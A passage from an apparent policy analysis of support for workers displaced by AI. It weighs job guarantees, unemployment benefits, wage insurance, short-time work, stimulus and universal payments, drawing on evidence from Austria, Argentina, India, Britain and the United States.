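| Jefes, Argentina, from 2002 | Unemployed heads of household, mainly with children | 150 pesos a month for at least 20 hours a week | Mostly community projects | No fixed limit per person |
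| India, 2005 law | Any rural household | Daily wage | Unskilled manual work | 100 days a year per household |
| India, since July 2026 | Any rural household | Daily wage | Unskilled manual work | 125 days a year per household |
| Future Jobs Fund, Britain, 2009–11 | Mainly people aged 18–24 on unemployment benefit for six months or more | Minimum wage, 25 hours a week | Jobs that benefit the community | Six months |
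| British youth guarantee, as announced in 2025 | People aged 18–21 on benefits who have looked for work for 18 months | Minimum wage, 25 hours a week | Subsidised jobs with employers | Six months |

Some displaced workers leave the labour force within months, so a scheme with a waiting period of nine or 18 months would miss them unless it also admitted people who had stopped looking for work. A shorter wait would reach more of them, but the scheme would also pay for many people who were about to find a job anyway.

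### The case for a guarantee in a downturn

The economist Hyman Minsky proposed that the government act as "employer of last resort" and hire anyone who wants a job at a fixed wage. The public payroll grows without a new law when firms lay people off, and it shrinks when firms start hiring again and people leave for better pay. In the meantime, workers earn a wage and avoid a long gap in employment, which can put employers off.

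A guarantee can also help people who never use it. Kasy and Lehner (2026) explain in *Welfare for the 21st century* that nobody has to accept a private job worse than the public one. If the guarantee paid $20 an hour, a warehouse paying $16 would have to raise wages, improve conditions or lose staff. This protection matters most in a slump, when workers have few other offers.

In 2018, Mark Paul, William Darity and Darrick Hamilton made one of the best-known American proposals, a permanent federal job guarantee for every adult, with a minimum salary of $24,600 and health insurance. They estimated that it would employ the equivalent of 9.7 million full-time workers at a cost of $543 billion a year.

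Another leading advocate, Pavlina Tcherneva, used to argue for the guarantee mainly as a way to stabilise the economy. In *After the Wreckage*, Tcherneva (2026) now considers that argument too narrow, because many jobs are insecure even in good times. She wants a permanent programme with health cover, paid leave and free childcare. Its workers would staff services such as clinics and nurseries.

Tcherneva's version would give displaced workers better jobs, but it fits less well with a payroll that shrinks in a boom. A nursery has to stay open even when its staff leave for better-paid work. Projects that can wait, such as clearing footpaths, are easier to expand and contract, but critics are more likely to dismiss them as make-work. Tcherneva accepts that no clear line separates guaranteed jobs from the rest of the public sector.

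### Proposals made in response to AI

Several American politicians have proposed public jobs in response to AI. During his campaign for governor of California, Steyer (2026) promised in *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* that every Californian affected by AI could get a well-paid job with benefits. A tax on companies' AI use, charged per token (the small units of text that models process), would help fund work on the electricity grid, housing, wildfire prevention and parks. The plan does not specify a wage, how long the jobs would last, or how officials would decide who counts as affected by AI.

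In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, also proposes taxing tokens, along with the computing power behind them. The revenue would fund a mass employment programme modelled on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. The government would adjust the tax rate so that the programme created jobs as fast as AI removed them. However, the programme would not give any individual a right to a job. Its funding could also fall short in a recession that began with a crash in the AI industry, since companies might use less AI just as more people needed work.

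The Working Families Party, a left-wing party that mostly backs Democrats, proposes placing people in union jobs instead of paying them a cash dividend. More than two dozen Democratic candidates and representatives support its wider set of proposals, according to Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for a jobs guarantee as part of her case for taxing AI companies.

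### The Marienthal experiment

The most detailed evidence from a rich country comes from Gramatneusiedl, a small Austrian town that includes the old factory settlement of Marienthal. After Marienthal's factory closed, researchers wrote a famous study in the early 1930s of how mass unemployment affects people. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident of the town who had been unemployed for at least nine months.

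Kasy and Lehner helped design the scheme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). Participants had about eight weeks of preparation. The employment service then tried to place them with ordinary employers, paying all of each participant's labour costs for three months and two thirds for the next nine. A new social enterprise employed those the service could not place. People could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but everyone who received an offer after the preparation accepted it. Of the 112 people who were eligible at some point, 80 found a job, 45 of them at the social enterprise.

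Kasy and Lehner randomly chose half of the first 62 participants to start four months before the rest. Those who started early had higher incomes and felt more secure, more active and more valued by others. Their physical health did not clearly change. Some of these benefits may have come from the extra money, about €390 a month, rather than from the work itself.

Kasy and Lehner also compared the participants with similar unemployed people in nearby towns. The table shows how many days the average person spent in each situation over the three and a half years.

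| | Marienthal | Other towns |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised work | 556 | 38 |
| Unsubsidised work or self-employment | 215 | 177 |
| Registered as unemployed | 275 | 717 |
| Outside the labour force | 201 | 314 |

The scheme kept people in work while it lasted, and participants spent about a third less time outside the labour force. But subsidised jobs account for 93% of the additional days worked. The figures stop at the end of the scheme, so they do not show how many participants were still working a year later.

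A different Austrian scheme, a temporary job guarantee for older people, gives more reason to expect lasting effects. In *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026) found that the employment gains came from participants moving to new firms and industries, not from staying in subsidised jobs. They found no measurable short-run effect on health.

### Argentina's emergency programme

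The Marienthal scheme was tiny, and a recession would require a much larger one. Argentina set up such a scheme, the Jefes programme, in 2002, when its economy had collapsed and more than a fifth of its labour force was unemployed. Within about a year, it had roughly 2 million participants. Municipalities and community groups found much of the work, such as running soup kitchens and repairing public buildings.

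This is the best reply to the objection that governments cannot find useful work quickly, but it is only a partial one because the programme had flaws. Pay was very low, at about $45 a month. Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion found in their 2004 evaluation that many participants did not meet the formal conditions and many eligible people were left out. The government closed enrolment after a few weeks, so people who lost their jobs later had no guarantee.

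Galasso and Ravallion found that the programme reduced unemployment and extreme poverty. Without it, about as many participants would have been outside the labour force as unemployed. A similar programme might therefore reach displaced workers who had given up looking for work, but it would also cost more because it would attract people who had not lost a job.

The government later moved many women from the programme to cash benefits. Tcherneva reports that the women preferred the jobs. She argues that such schemes disappoint because governments underfund them and design them to be temporary.

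### India's guarantee and its replacement

India has run by far the largest jobs guarantee. Its 2005 law entitled every rural household to at least 100 days of unskilled manual work a year. If a state did not provide work within 15 days, it had to pay an unemployment allowance, as PRS Legislative Research's *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* explains.

The scheme expanded when the pandemic sent millions of city workers back to their villages. The number of days worked rose from about 2.65 billion in 2019–20 to 3.89 billion in 2020–21. But participating households have averaged only 38 to 52 days a year since 2008–09, far short of the guaranteed 100, and averaged 43 in 2025–26, according to The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026). Some households wanted fewer than 100 days, so not all of the gap is work the scheme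 failed to provide.

A new law replaced the scheme on 1 July 2026. It raises the entitlement to 125 days but pauses the work for 60 days in the busiest farming seasons, so that farmers can find labour. The national government used to pay all the wages, but most states must now pay 40% of the cost, according to The News Minute. Sangeetha G (2026), in *VB G RAM G*, reports that the states' bill could rise fourfold to 353 billion rupees.

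The most important change in a downturn is to the budget. Spending used to depend on the demand for work. The national government now sets a spending ceiling for each state in advance, and states must pay for anything above it, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. In a recession, states would have to cover this extra spending just as their tax revenue was falling, so some would probably offer less work than the law promised.

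Work fell from 153 million days to 77 million in the new scheme's first month, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam (2026). The Indian financial news site Moneycontrol (2026) reports that government sources blamed the sowing-season pause, delays in switching to the scheme and lower migration. The total had reached 317 million days by 24 September, according to IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026), so the pace picked up after July. It is too early to tell how much of the fall came from the new funding rules.

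### Britain's temporary jobs for young people

Britain's Future Jobs Fund is a closer match for graduates who cannot find a first job. The government set it up in 2009, during the recession, and paid employers up to £6,500 for each six-month job, many of them at councils and charities. The fund created about 105,000 jobs in a year and a half, which also suggests a government can find work for people fairly quickly.

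The Department for Work and Pensions found in a 2012 evaluation that, two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in unsubsidised work than similar young people who had not taken part. It estimated the net cost to the government at about £3,100 per participant and the net benefit to society at about £7,750. The government did not choose participants at random, so greater motivation among them may explain part of the gain. Still, this is one of the better results for public job creation, and most participants looked for their next job in a weak labour market.

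Britain's youth guarantee, announced in 2025, offers similar jobs, with about 55,000 places planned over three years. It was due to start in spring 2026, so it has no long-term results. In its original form, it would do little for most new graduates, because someone who finished a degree at 21 and then searched for 18 months would be too old to join.

### What would it cost?

An American scheme that employed 500,000 people for a year, at 35 hours a week and $20 an hour (the wage Tcherneva uses as an example), would pay each person $36,400. If benefits, supervision and materials added another 50%, the scheme would cost $54,600 per person, or $27.3 billion in total, which is a little under 0.1% of US GDP.

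A jobs guarantee would cost much more in a deep recession. In 2010, more than 6 million Americans had been unemployed for at least 27 weeks. Employing 6 million people on the same terms would cost about $330 billion a year, or roughly 1% of GDP. The government would recover some of this through taxes and lower spending on benefits.

The Austrian scheme looks far cheaper, mostly because it replaced benefits that Austria would otherwise have paid. The version of the study accepted for publication, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), puts the cost at €237 per participant per month, or €1.4 billion a year for 500,000 people. In the 2025 version, similar people in other towns received €723 a month in benefits, compared with €234 for those in Marienthal. American unemployment benefits usually stop after 26 weeks at most, so employing someone who has been out of work for a year would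 save much less.

The 2025 version also reported that participants' income rose by as much as the scheme cost. The accepted version puts the rise at €102 a month, less than half of the €237. The case for the scheme therefore depends largely on how much people value the other benefits of having a job.

### Does it take workers or jobs from other employers?

A jobs guarantee could harm other employers by attracting their staff, or harm other workers if participants do their jobs more cheaply. Kasy and Lehner found no evidence that the guarantee in Marienthal displaced ordinary jobs. If every guaranteed job had destroyed an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen from about 3% to 4.5%, and they saw no such increase.

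This makes complete displacement unlikely, but some remains possible. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while total unemployment fell by only about one point. Roughly three in ten of the comparison towns did at least as well on total unemployment, so the one-point fall could be due to chance. The data also covered a larger area than the town, which made any effect harder to detect.

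The Marienthal pilot also could not test what happens when a guarantee pays more than private firms do. Participants earned the minimum that Austrian employers already had to pay, and they could join only after nine months of unemployment. A $20 guarantee open to everyone would attract people from existing jobs. Tcherneva sees this as an advantage because it forces employers to improve their offers. A small firm that could not afford better offers might close, although in a recession it could more easily replace the people who left.

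Kasy and Lehner cite a large experiment in which better administration of India's rural jobs guarantee had strong positive effects on the wider labour market and did not reduce private employment. This result may not carry over to American office workers, because their employers are very different from those of rural labourers.

Public employers may also replace their own staff with workers hired under the guarantee. A council has less reason to keep its gardeners if the national government will pay for others. The Future Jobs Fund tried to prevent this by requiring that the jobs be ones that would not otherwise exist, which is hard to check.

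### Do participants stay too long?

People may search less if they know a guaranteed job is coming. In Kasy and Lehner's model, an unemployed person searches harder until

c′(λ) = V(job) − V(unemployed),

where λ is the chance of finding an ordinary job and c′(λ) is the cost of raising that chance a little further. As the ninth month approaches, being unemployed becomes less bad because the guaranteed job is closer. The right-hand side shrinks, so people should search less. If the guaranteed job is better than an ordinary one, those who get it should stop searching altogether.

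In Marienthal, unemployed people moved into work faster than those in comparison towns in every month before they became eligible for a guaranteed job. Kasy and Lehner suggest in *Welfare for the 21st century* that knowing a job was coming may have made repeated rejections less demoralising. However, they had not planned this comparison in advance, and other differences between the towns could explain the faster moves into work.

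A time limit on guaranteed jobs prevents very long stays, but it can send people back to unemployment while the labour market is still weak. In the US, someone who started a six-month job in early 2009 would have finished it when unemployment was higher than when they started. A guarantee for a recession would work better if the limit depended on the state of the labour market.

Reviews, including Card and colleagues', have found that public job creation does little for people's later employment. Kasy and Lehner reply that their scheme aimed mainly to improve participants' lives, and that many participants were unlikely to get an ordinary job anyway. This defence is reasonable for a scheme serving people who have been unemployed for years, but weaker for one serving a 35-year-old analyst, who has about 30 years of work ahead and needs a route back to a career.

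### Would the jobs suit an analyst or a clerk?

Marienthal's first participants had been unemployed for an average of about four and a half of the previous ten years. Just under half had more than the compulsory minimum of schooling, and about 30% had a recorded health condition or disability. Most of them had little in common with a clerk who has just lost a job of 15 years.

The work was mostly manual too. Of the 39 jobs created at the social enterprise by November 2022, 31 were for carpenters, tailors, gardeners and renovation workers. Ordinary employers provided more office work, with about ten of their 29 jobs in offices, including six for clerks and one for a call centre agent. AI can now do many of the tasks in those office jobs. India's guarantee is even further from office work. Its 375 permitted kinds of project are mainly for water supply, rural infrastructure and farming livelihoods,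 according to IANS's *Centre expands rural job scheme* (2026).

Some participants did get work that used their education. One 60-year-old with several degrees had made more than 600 applications in three years before the scheme hired him to document Marienthal's history with the local museum. Finding jobs like that for 100,000 people would be much harder.

Pay would be another problem. A clerk who had earned $42,000 would take a 13% pay cut in the $36,400 job used in the cost estimate, while an analyst who had earned $90,000 would take a 60% cut. The analyst might do better to keep searching, at least until her savings ran low. A lower-level job could also hurt her later applications, as such jobs did in the experiment by Farber, Silverman and von Wachter.

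Tcherneva's plan to rebuild public agencies is a better match for displaced workers. She points out that the United States has 350 federal investigators to oversee safety at about 500,000 trucking companies. A displaced insurance analyst could probably learn to check safety records. But new inspectors need training, and an agency would want to keep them after the recession, so these would be permanent government jobs rather than an emergency guarantee. Agencies may also give much of the paperwork to AI.

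Kasy and Lehner think that a guaranteed job may help long-term unemployed people more than cash would, but that cash may be better for people without such disadvantages. A recently displaced analyst probably belongs in the second group. If she is still unemployed after a year or two of rejections, a guaranteed job could help her more than money alone.

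## What can benefits, wage insurance and economic stimulus do?

Unemployment benefits and wage insurance can replace some of the income people lose when they lose a job, and economic stimulus can create other jobs. None of them is likely to bring back work that firms have automated, and most do little for young people whom employers are not hiring. The evidence comes from earlier recessions and from workers displaced by foreign trade, not from people displaced by generative AI.

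### Who gets unemployment benefits?

US states pay unemployment benefits to people who lost a job through no fault of their own, are looking for work, and earned enough in a set period before the job loss, usually about 12 months. A graduate who has never had a job usually gets nothing because she has no earnings record. A freelance translator whose clients switch to AI usually gets nothing either, because payroll taxes on employers fund the system and he has no employer.

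The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost 75% of unemployed people potentially eligible for unemployment insurance had not applied, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a brief from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth. Confusing rules and a complicated application process are among the reasons.

The amount also depends heavily on the state. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop after 12. Some states, including Florida and Arizona, replace less than 15% of average weekly wages. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get $13,000 in total from a state that replaced half their wages for 26 weeks, but only $1,800 from one that replaced 15% for 12 weeks.

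In 2020, Congress temporarily let self-employed and gig workers claim unemployment benefits. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* reports that the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88%, although it was 90% in California and 25% in Florida. One proposal would go further and create a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for people who are looking for work but don't qualify for ordinary benefits. Because it would cover first-time jobseekers, it is one of the few measures that would help graduates shut out of office jobs. Paying $250 a week for 26 weeks to 500,000 people would cost about $3.3 billion, some of which would go to graduates who were about to find work anyway.

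Even a generous benefit leaves many displaced Americans without affordable health insurance. Edwards (2026) considers this the main obstacle to supporting people through long unemployment. Workers who keep their former employer's plan must pay the employer's share of the cost as well as their own.

### What longer benefits did after 2008

A permanent programme, in place since 1970, can add 13 to 20 weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment. Equitable Growth says the programme's triggers are flawed, and Congress has passed temporary expansions nine times. After 2008, these expansions raised the maximum to 99 weeks in the hardest-hit states.

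In *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search in the Great Recession*, Rothstein (2011) estimated that the extensions of unemployment benefits raised the unemployment rate in early 2011, then about 9%, by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. At least half of that increase came from people who kept looking for work when they would otherwise have left the labour force. People searching less or turning down jobs, the usual objection to longer benefits, therefore added at most a quarter of a point, or about 380,000 people.

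Henry Farber and Robert Valletta reached a similar conclusion in *Do Extended Unemployment Benefits Lengthen Unemployment Spells?* (2015), which also covered the extensions of the early 2000s. The extensions made unemployment last slightly longer, mainly because fewer people gave up searching. Farber, Rothstein and Valletta then studied the withdrawal of the extra weeks of benefits in 2012 and 2013. Losing benefits made people more likely to leave the labour force but had little effect on whether they found work.

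Longer benefits could therefore keep some workers displaced by AI in the labour force until hiring recovers. But recipients have to look for work to be paid, so some may be applying for jobs they have little hope of getting. Staying in the labour force helps them only if it eventually leads to a job.

These studies mostly compare individuals, so they could miss an effect on employers. If benefits make workers hold out for higher pay, firms may advertise fewer jobs, which hurts people with and without benefits. Marcus Hagedorn and colleagues argued that this effect was large after 2008. But Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis (2019) studied cases in which errors in the first estimates of a state's unemployment rate had triggered extra weeks of benefits, and concluded that the extensions raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. Unemployment benefits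 also kept 3.2 million people out of poverty in 2010, according to a Census Bureau estimate cited in the Economic Policy Institute's *What's UI got to do with it?*

AI displacement might not trigger an extension of unemployment benefits. If 200,000 bookkeepers lost their jobs and none found another, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. Bookkeepers would struggle to find work, but their benefits would end on the normal date because the overall labour market still looked healthy. A trigger based on how long people in an occupation take to find work would suit them better, although monthly figures for single occupations are very imprecise.

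### Paying part of the wage gap

Wage insurance pays displaced workers who take a lower-paid job. The main American scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers displaced by foreign trade. From 2009, it paid people aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. The total was capped at $10,000 for most of the time the scheme ran, and anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year got nothing.

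A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 a year would receive $5,000 a year and reach the $10,000 cap after two years. One whose pay fell from $60,000 to $36,000 would receive $1,000 a month and reach the cap after ten months. An analyst whose pay fell from $90,000 to $60,000 would get nothing, despite losing $30,000 a year.

Wage insurance makes it more worthwhile to keep searching. The bookkeeper in her early sixties gave up when she had a 10% monthly chance of finding a job that paid $2,400 a month. If her old job had paid $3,000, wage insurance would raise her income in the new one to $2,700. Her expected gain from a month's search would rise from $800 to $1,400, more than the $1,000 that searching costs her. Unlike unemployment benefits, wage insurance would pay her only if she took a job.

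Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested the scheme on about 76,500 workers from roughly 1,000 firms. They compared people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with people who lost them just after. Disability benefits also become easier to get at that age, so they made the same comparison among workers whose firms were refused trade assistance and subtracted that difference from the first.

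In the first two years after losing their jobs, people eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed than people just too young to qualify. The employment gap disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more than the younger group's total of $68,630, not counting the subsidy. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers spent about four fewer months out of work over the four years.

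Hyman and colleagues found no sign of lower pay or worse employers among eligible workers, although critics had worried that the subsidy would push people into bad jobs and leave them there when it ended. The subsidy also did not help people move into growing industries, which supporters had hoped it would do. The government gained more from extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits than it spent on the payments.

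This is some of the strongest evidence for any measure aimed at displaced workers, and the scheme worked about as well in areas of high unemployment as elsewhere. But it was very small (fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible), and employers did not know which applicants qualified. *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), the researchers' own summary, warns that under a much larger scheme employers might offer lower wages because they knew the government would make up part of the difference. In a recession, subsidised workers might also take jobs that others would have got, as participants in the French job-search programme did.

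The effect of wage insurance also depends on its eligibility rules. A Canadian trial offered to cover 75% of the difference between participants' old and new wages but had only modest effects, partly because participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks and many could not. A deadline like that would exclude more people in a downturn. A German scheme required people to apply before they started the new job, and few did.

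Having to move to a lower-paid occupation is one of the main sources of loss for workers displaced by AI, and wage insurance addresses it. But on Davis and von Wachter's averages, $10,000 would cover only 16% of the 20-year cost of losing a $60,000 job when unemployment is below 5%, and 6% when unemployment is 8% or more. The earnings limit would also have to rise to include analysts and programmers, which would raise the scheme's cost, and nobody has tested whether it works as well for them or for people under 50. Wage insurance can't help new graduates, who have no previous wage to insure.

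Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* nevertheless proposes federal wage insurance and a national minimum unemployment benefit. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes combining longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance in one programme for people displaced by AI.

### Cutting hours instead of jobs

Short-time work keeps people in their jobs while demand is low. If an office with 100 staff has a fifth less work, it can move everyone to a four-day week instead of dismissing 20 people. The state then pays part of the lost wages. If it pays half, someone on $60,000 a year receives $54,000 for working 20% less.

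Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's short-time work scheme during the Great Recession in *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions*. Only firms above a certain size in certain industries could join, so they could compare eligible firms with similar ineligible ones. The scheme greatly reduced hours per worker and kept substantially more people employed. But less productive firms were more likely to use it, and it gave workers little protection in the long run. When the fall in demand lasted, the scheme also kept workers in weak firms and slowed the growth of stronger ones.

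That is a serious problem if AI has taken over the work. An insurer that no longer needs 20 of its claims clerks will still not need them when the economy recovers. It could use the subsidised period to install the software that replaces them.

Delaying a layoff until after the recession could still be valuable, because jobs are easier to find then. By Davis and von Wachter's estimates, a worker who loses a $60,000 job loses about $41,000 less in the long run if unemployment is 5% instead of 8%. Keeping all 100 people on a four-day week for 18 months would cost the state $900,000, or $45,000 for each of the 20 layoffs it postponed, though the state would save some of that in unemployment benefits. So the delay might be worth roughly what it costs, provided the recession ended on time and the clerks used their free day to look for other work. But technology would be displacing these clerks,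 so a recovery might help them less than it helped the average worker in those estimates.

Short-time work would not help people the insurer never hired. It could also reduce hiring, since a firm that has kept all its staff can increase their hours before recruiting.

### Can stimulus bring back automated jobs?

In a recession, the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates, which encourages people and businesses to borrow and spend. The government can also cut taxes or spend more itself. Either way, customers buy more and firms need more workers. But a firm that has automated needs fewer additional workers than it once did to meet the same increase in sales.

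Suppose 50 clerks handle 100,000 insurance claims a year, and software then takes over 80% of the work, leaving ten clerks. A 10% rise in claims would now create one job instead of five. Stimulus would have to increase the number of claims fivefold to bring back all 50 jobs, so most of the displaced clerks would have to find work elsewhere. Stimulus can still help them, because higher spending also creates jobs in shops, hospitals and construction firms, although these may pay a former clerk much less. If growth lasts, as it did in the 2010s, labor force participation can recover too.

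How much lower interest rates would help exposed workers depends partly on why hiring slowed. If high interest rates caused most of the decline in junior office jobs, as Iscenko and Curto Millet argue, lower rates should restore many of those jobs. If AI caused the decline, rate cuts would mainly create jobs in other occupations. Exposed occupations do not seem especially sensitive to interest rates, so cuts may do little for workers in them.

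The Federal Reserve also has to judge how much unemployment it can remove without causing inflation. If AI has raised the natural rate of unemployment and officials treat the increase as an ordinary slump, they could cut interest rates too far and raise inflation, which was already 3.7% in late 2026. But too little stimulus would probably do more harm in a deep recession. If unemployment rose from 4% to 8% and AI had permanently added one percentage point, five times Ahn and Carollo's estimate of the rise so far, weak demand would account for the other three points. Refusing to stimulate the economy because some jobs were gone for good would leave millions of people out of work unnecessarily.

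Public spending can favour jobs that AI is less able to do, while interest rates affect the whole economy. Hiring more nurses or repairing more bridges would create work directly, although a displaced accountant would need training for either job. Unlike public spending on care, lower interest rates also make it cheaper to invest in automation.

Spending adds to government debt, and AI makes the future size of that debt hard to predict. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner analyse scenarios that combine faster growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a larger share of income for owners of capital. They favour policies that would work in several of these scenarios. Fast growth would make support for displaced workers easier to afford. But if income shifted from wages to capital, the government would collect less from payroll taxes just as more people needed help.

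### The case for full employment

The Economic Policy Institute, a research group that supports stronger unions, argues that low unemployment is the best protection for workers. When jobs are plentiful, workers can leave an employer that uses AI to cut pay or speed up work. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, the institute's Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer attribute slow wage growth mainly to the decline of unions, a lower real minimum wage and other policy choices that weakened workers, and think technology contributed little.

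At an event in May 2026, they said their alarm about AI was "pretty low" because the economy is always absorbing new technology. Economic Policy Institute (2026) summarises their advice as better social insurance, fewer barriers to forming unions and sustained low unemployment.

This advice is useful whether or not AI displaces many people. But low unemployment has not so far kept pay rising faster than prices, or stopped job-finding in exposed occupations from weakening. Unions would take a long time to make up for this, because just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to one. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) notes that workers in the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members. Unions can also negotiate more easily for their members than for people a firm has decided not to hire.

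### Cash for everyone

Some politicians and technology executives want to pay every American a share of the wealth AI creates. This would give each displaced worker little, because the money would be divided among everyone. Giving $1,000 a year to each of about 275 million adults would cost $275 billion, but a displaced clerk who had earned $42,000 would still have lost almost all her income. The same sum would give each of the 6.9 million unemployed people nearly $40,000.

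Unlike unemployment benefits, universal payments reach graduates, freelancers and people who have stopped looking for work, and nobody loses them by taking a job. Officials also don't have to decide whether AI caused a layoff. But a payment large enough to live on would be very expensive, and it might lead some people to work less.

Sperling, a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, objects in *On AI* (2026) that universal payments were originally promoted as a way to live with permanently high unemployment. He wants full employment to be the goal instead. If AI causes only short spells of unemployment, Marinescu favours insurance that also encourages people to return to work. If jobs become permanently scarce, she thinks an income guarantee makes more sense, because paying people without jobs then does less to discourage work. The labour market of late 2026 is much closer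 to the first case.

### Requiring notice of AI layoffs

Federal law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. That gives people two months to start looking for another job while they are still being paid. Several states and members of Congress want employers to say whether AI was a reason for the job cuts.

New York added a question about automation to its layoff-notice form in 2025. The bipartisan federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, as introduced in November 2025, would go further by requiring large employers to report both layoffs and jobs they decided not to fill because of AI. In June 2026, Brookings still described the federal measure and similar state proposals as bills.

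Employers would still choose which reason to give, so reports would be more useful if they included facts that officials could check, such as which tasks the software had taken over. Layoff notices also miss gradual cuts, because a company that shrinks by not replacing workers who leave may never have to give notice.

Some states restrict automation directly. Illinois passed laws in 2025 that ban the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. These laws may protect those jobs, but they can also keep prices high, and they don't help people in the office jobs where hiring has slowed.

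### Should help be specific to AI?

The main policy packages differ on whether workers displaced by AI need separate help. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about AI does not justify failing to pass measures that would help workers now. The group's earlier briefs mainly propose general reforms. Brookings instead sorts possible responses into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence what workers and employers choose, "buffers" against lost income, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week or public ownership of AI wealth.

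| Group | Main argument | For people who lose jobs | For people who are not hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equitable Growth | Act now, despite the uncertainty | National minimum standards for benefits, with automatic expansion | Jobseeker's allowance |
| Economic Policy Institute | Employer power is the main problem | Stronger social insurance and unions | Sustained low unemployment |
| Brookings | No single measure is enough | Better safety net, retraining and limits on automation | Routes into nursing and skilled trades |

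The Brookings framework covers more of the problem, including the decisions that lead firms to replace people. It is less clear about which measures should come first or how much they would cost. A separate Brookings article, *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, argues for targeted measures because AI will affect some workers much more than others.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues against targeted aid because nobody knows which workers to target. If the government had created a wage subsidy for radiologists when AI seemed about to replace them, it would have wasted the money. A programme for early-career workers could also miss those most in need if mid-career workers turned out to need more help. General unemployment insurance would pay whoever lost a job.

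That is a good argument against a separate benefit for people who can prove that AI displaced them, but AI can still make gaps in a general system matter more. One gap is the lack of support for first-time jobseekers, which would be worth addressing even if interest rates or remote work had caused most of the decline in junior hiring. Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*, similarly says that preparing for a downturn does not require knowing how fast or how widely AI will displace workers. Automatic extensions of unemployment benefits need to be in law before a recession begins, because people who lose their jobs in its first months may otherwise run out of benefits while Congress is still debating.
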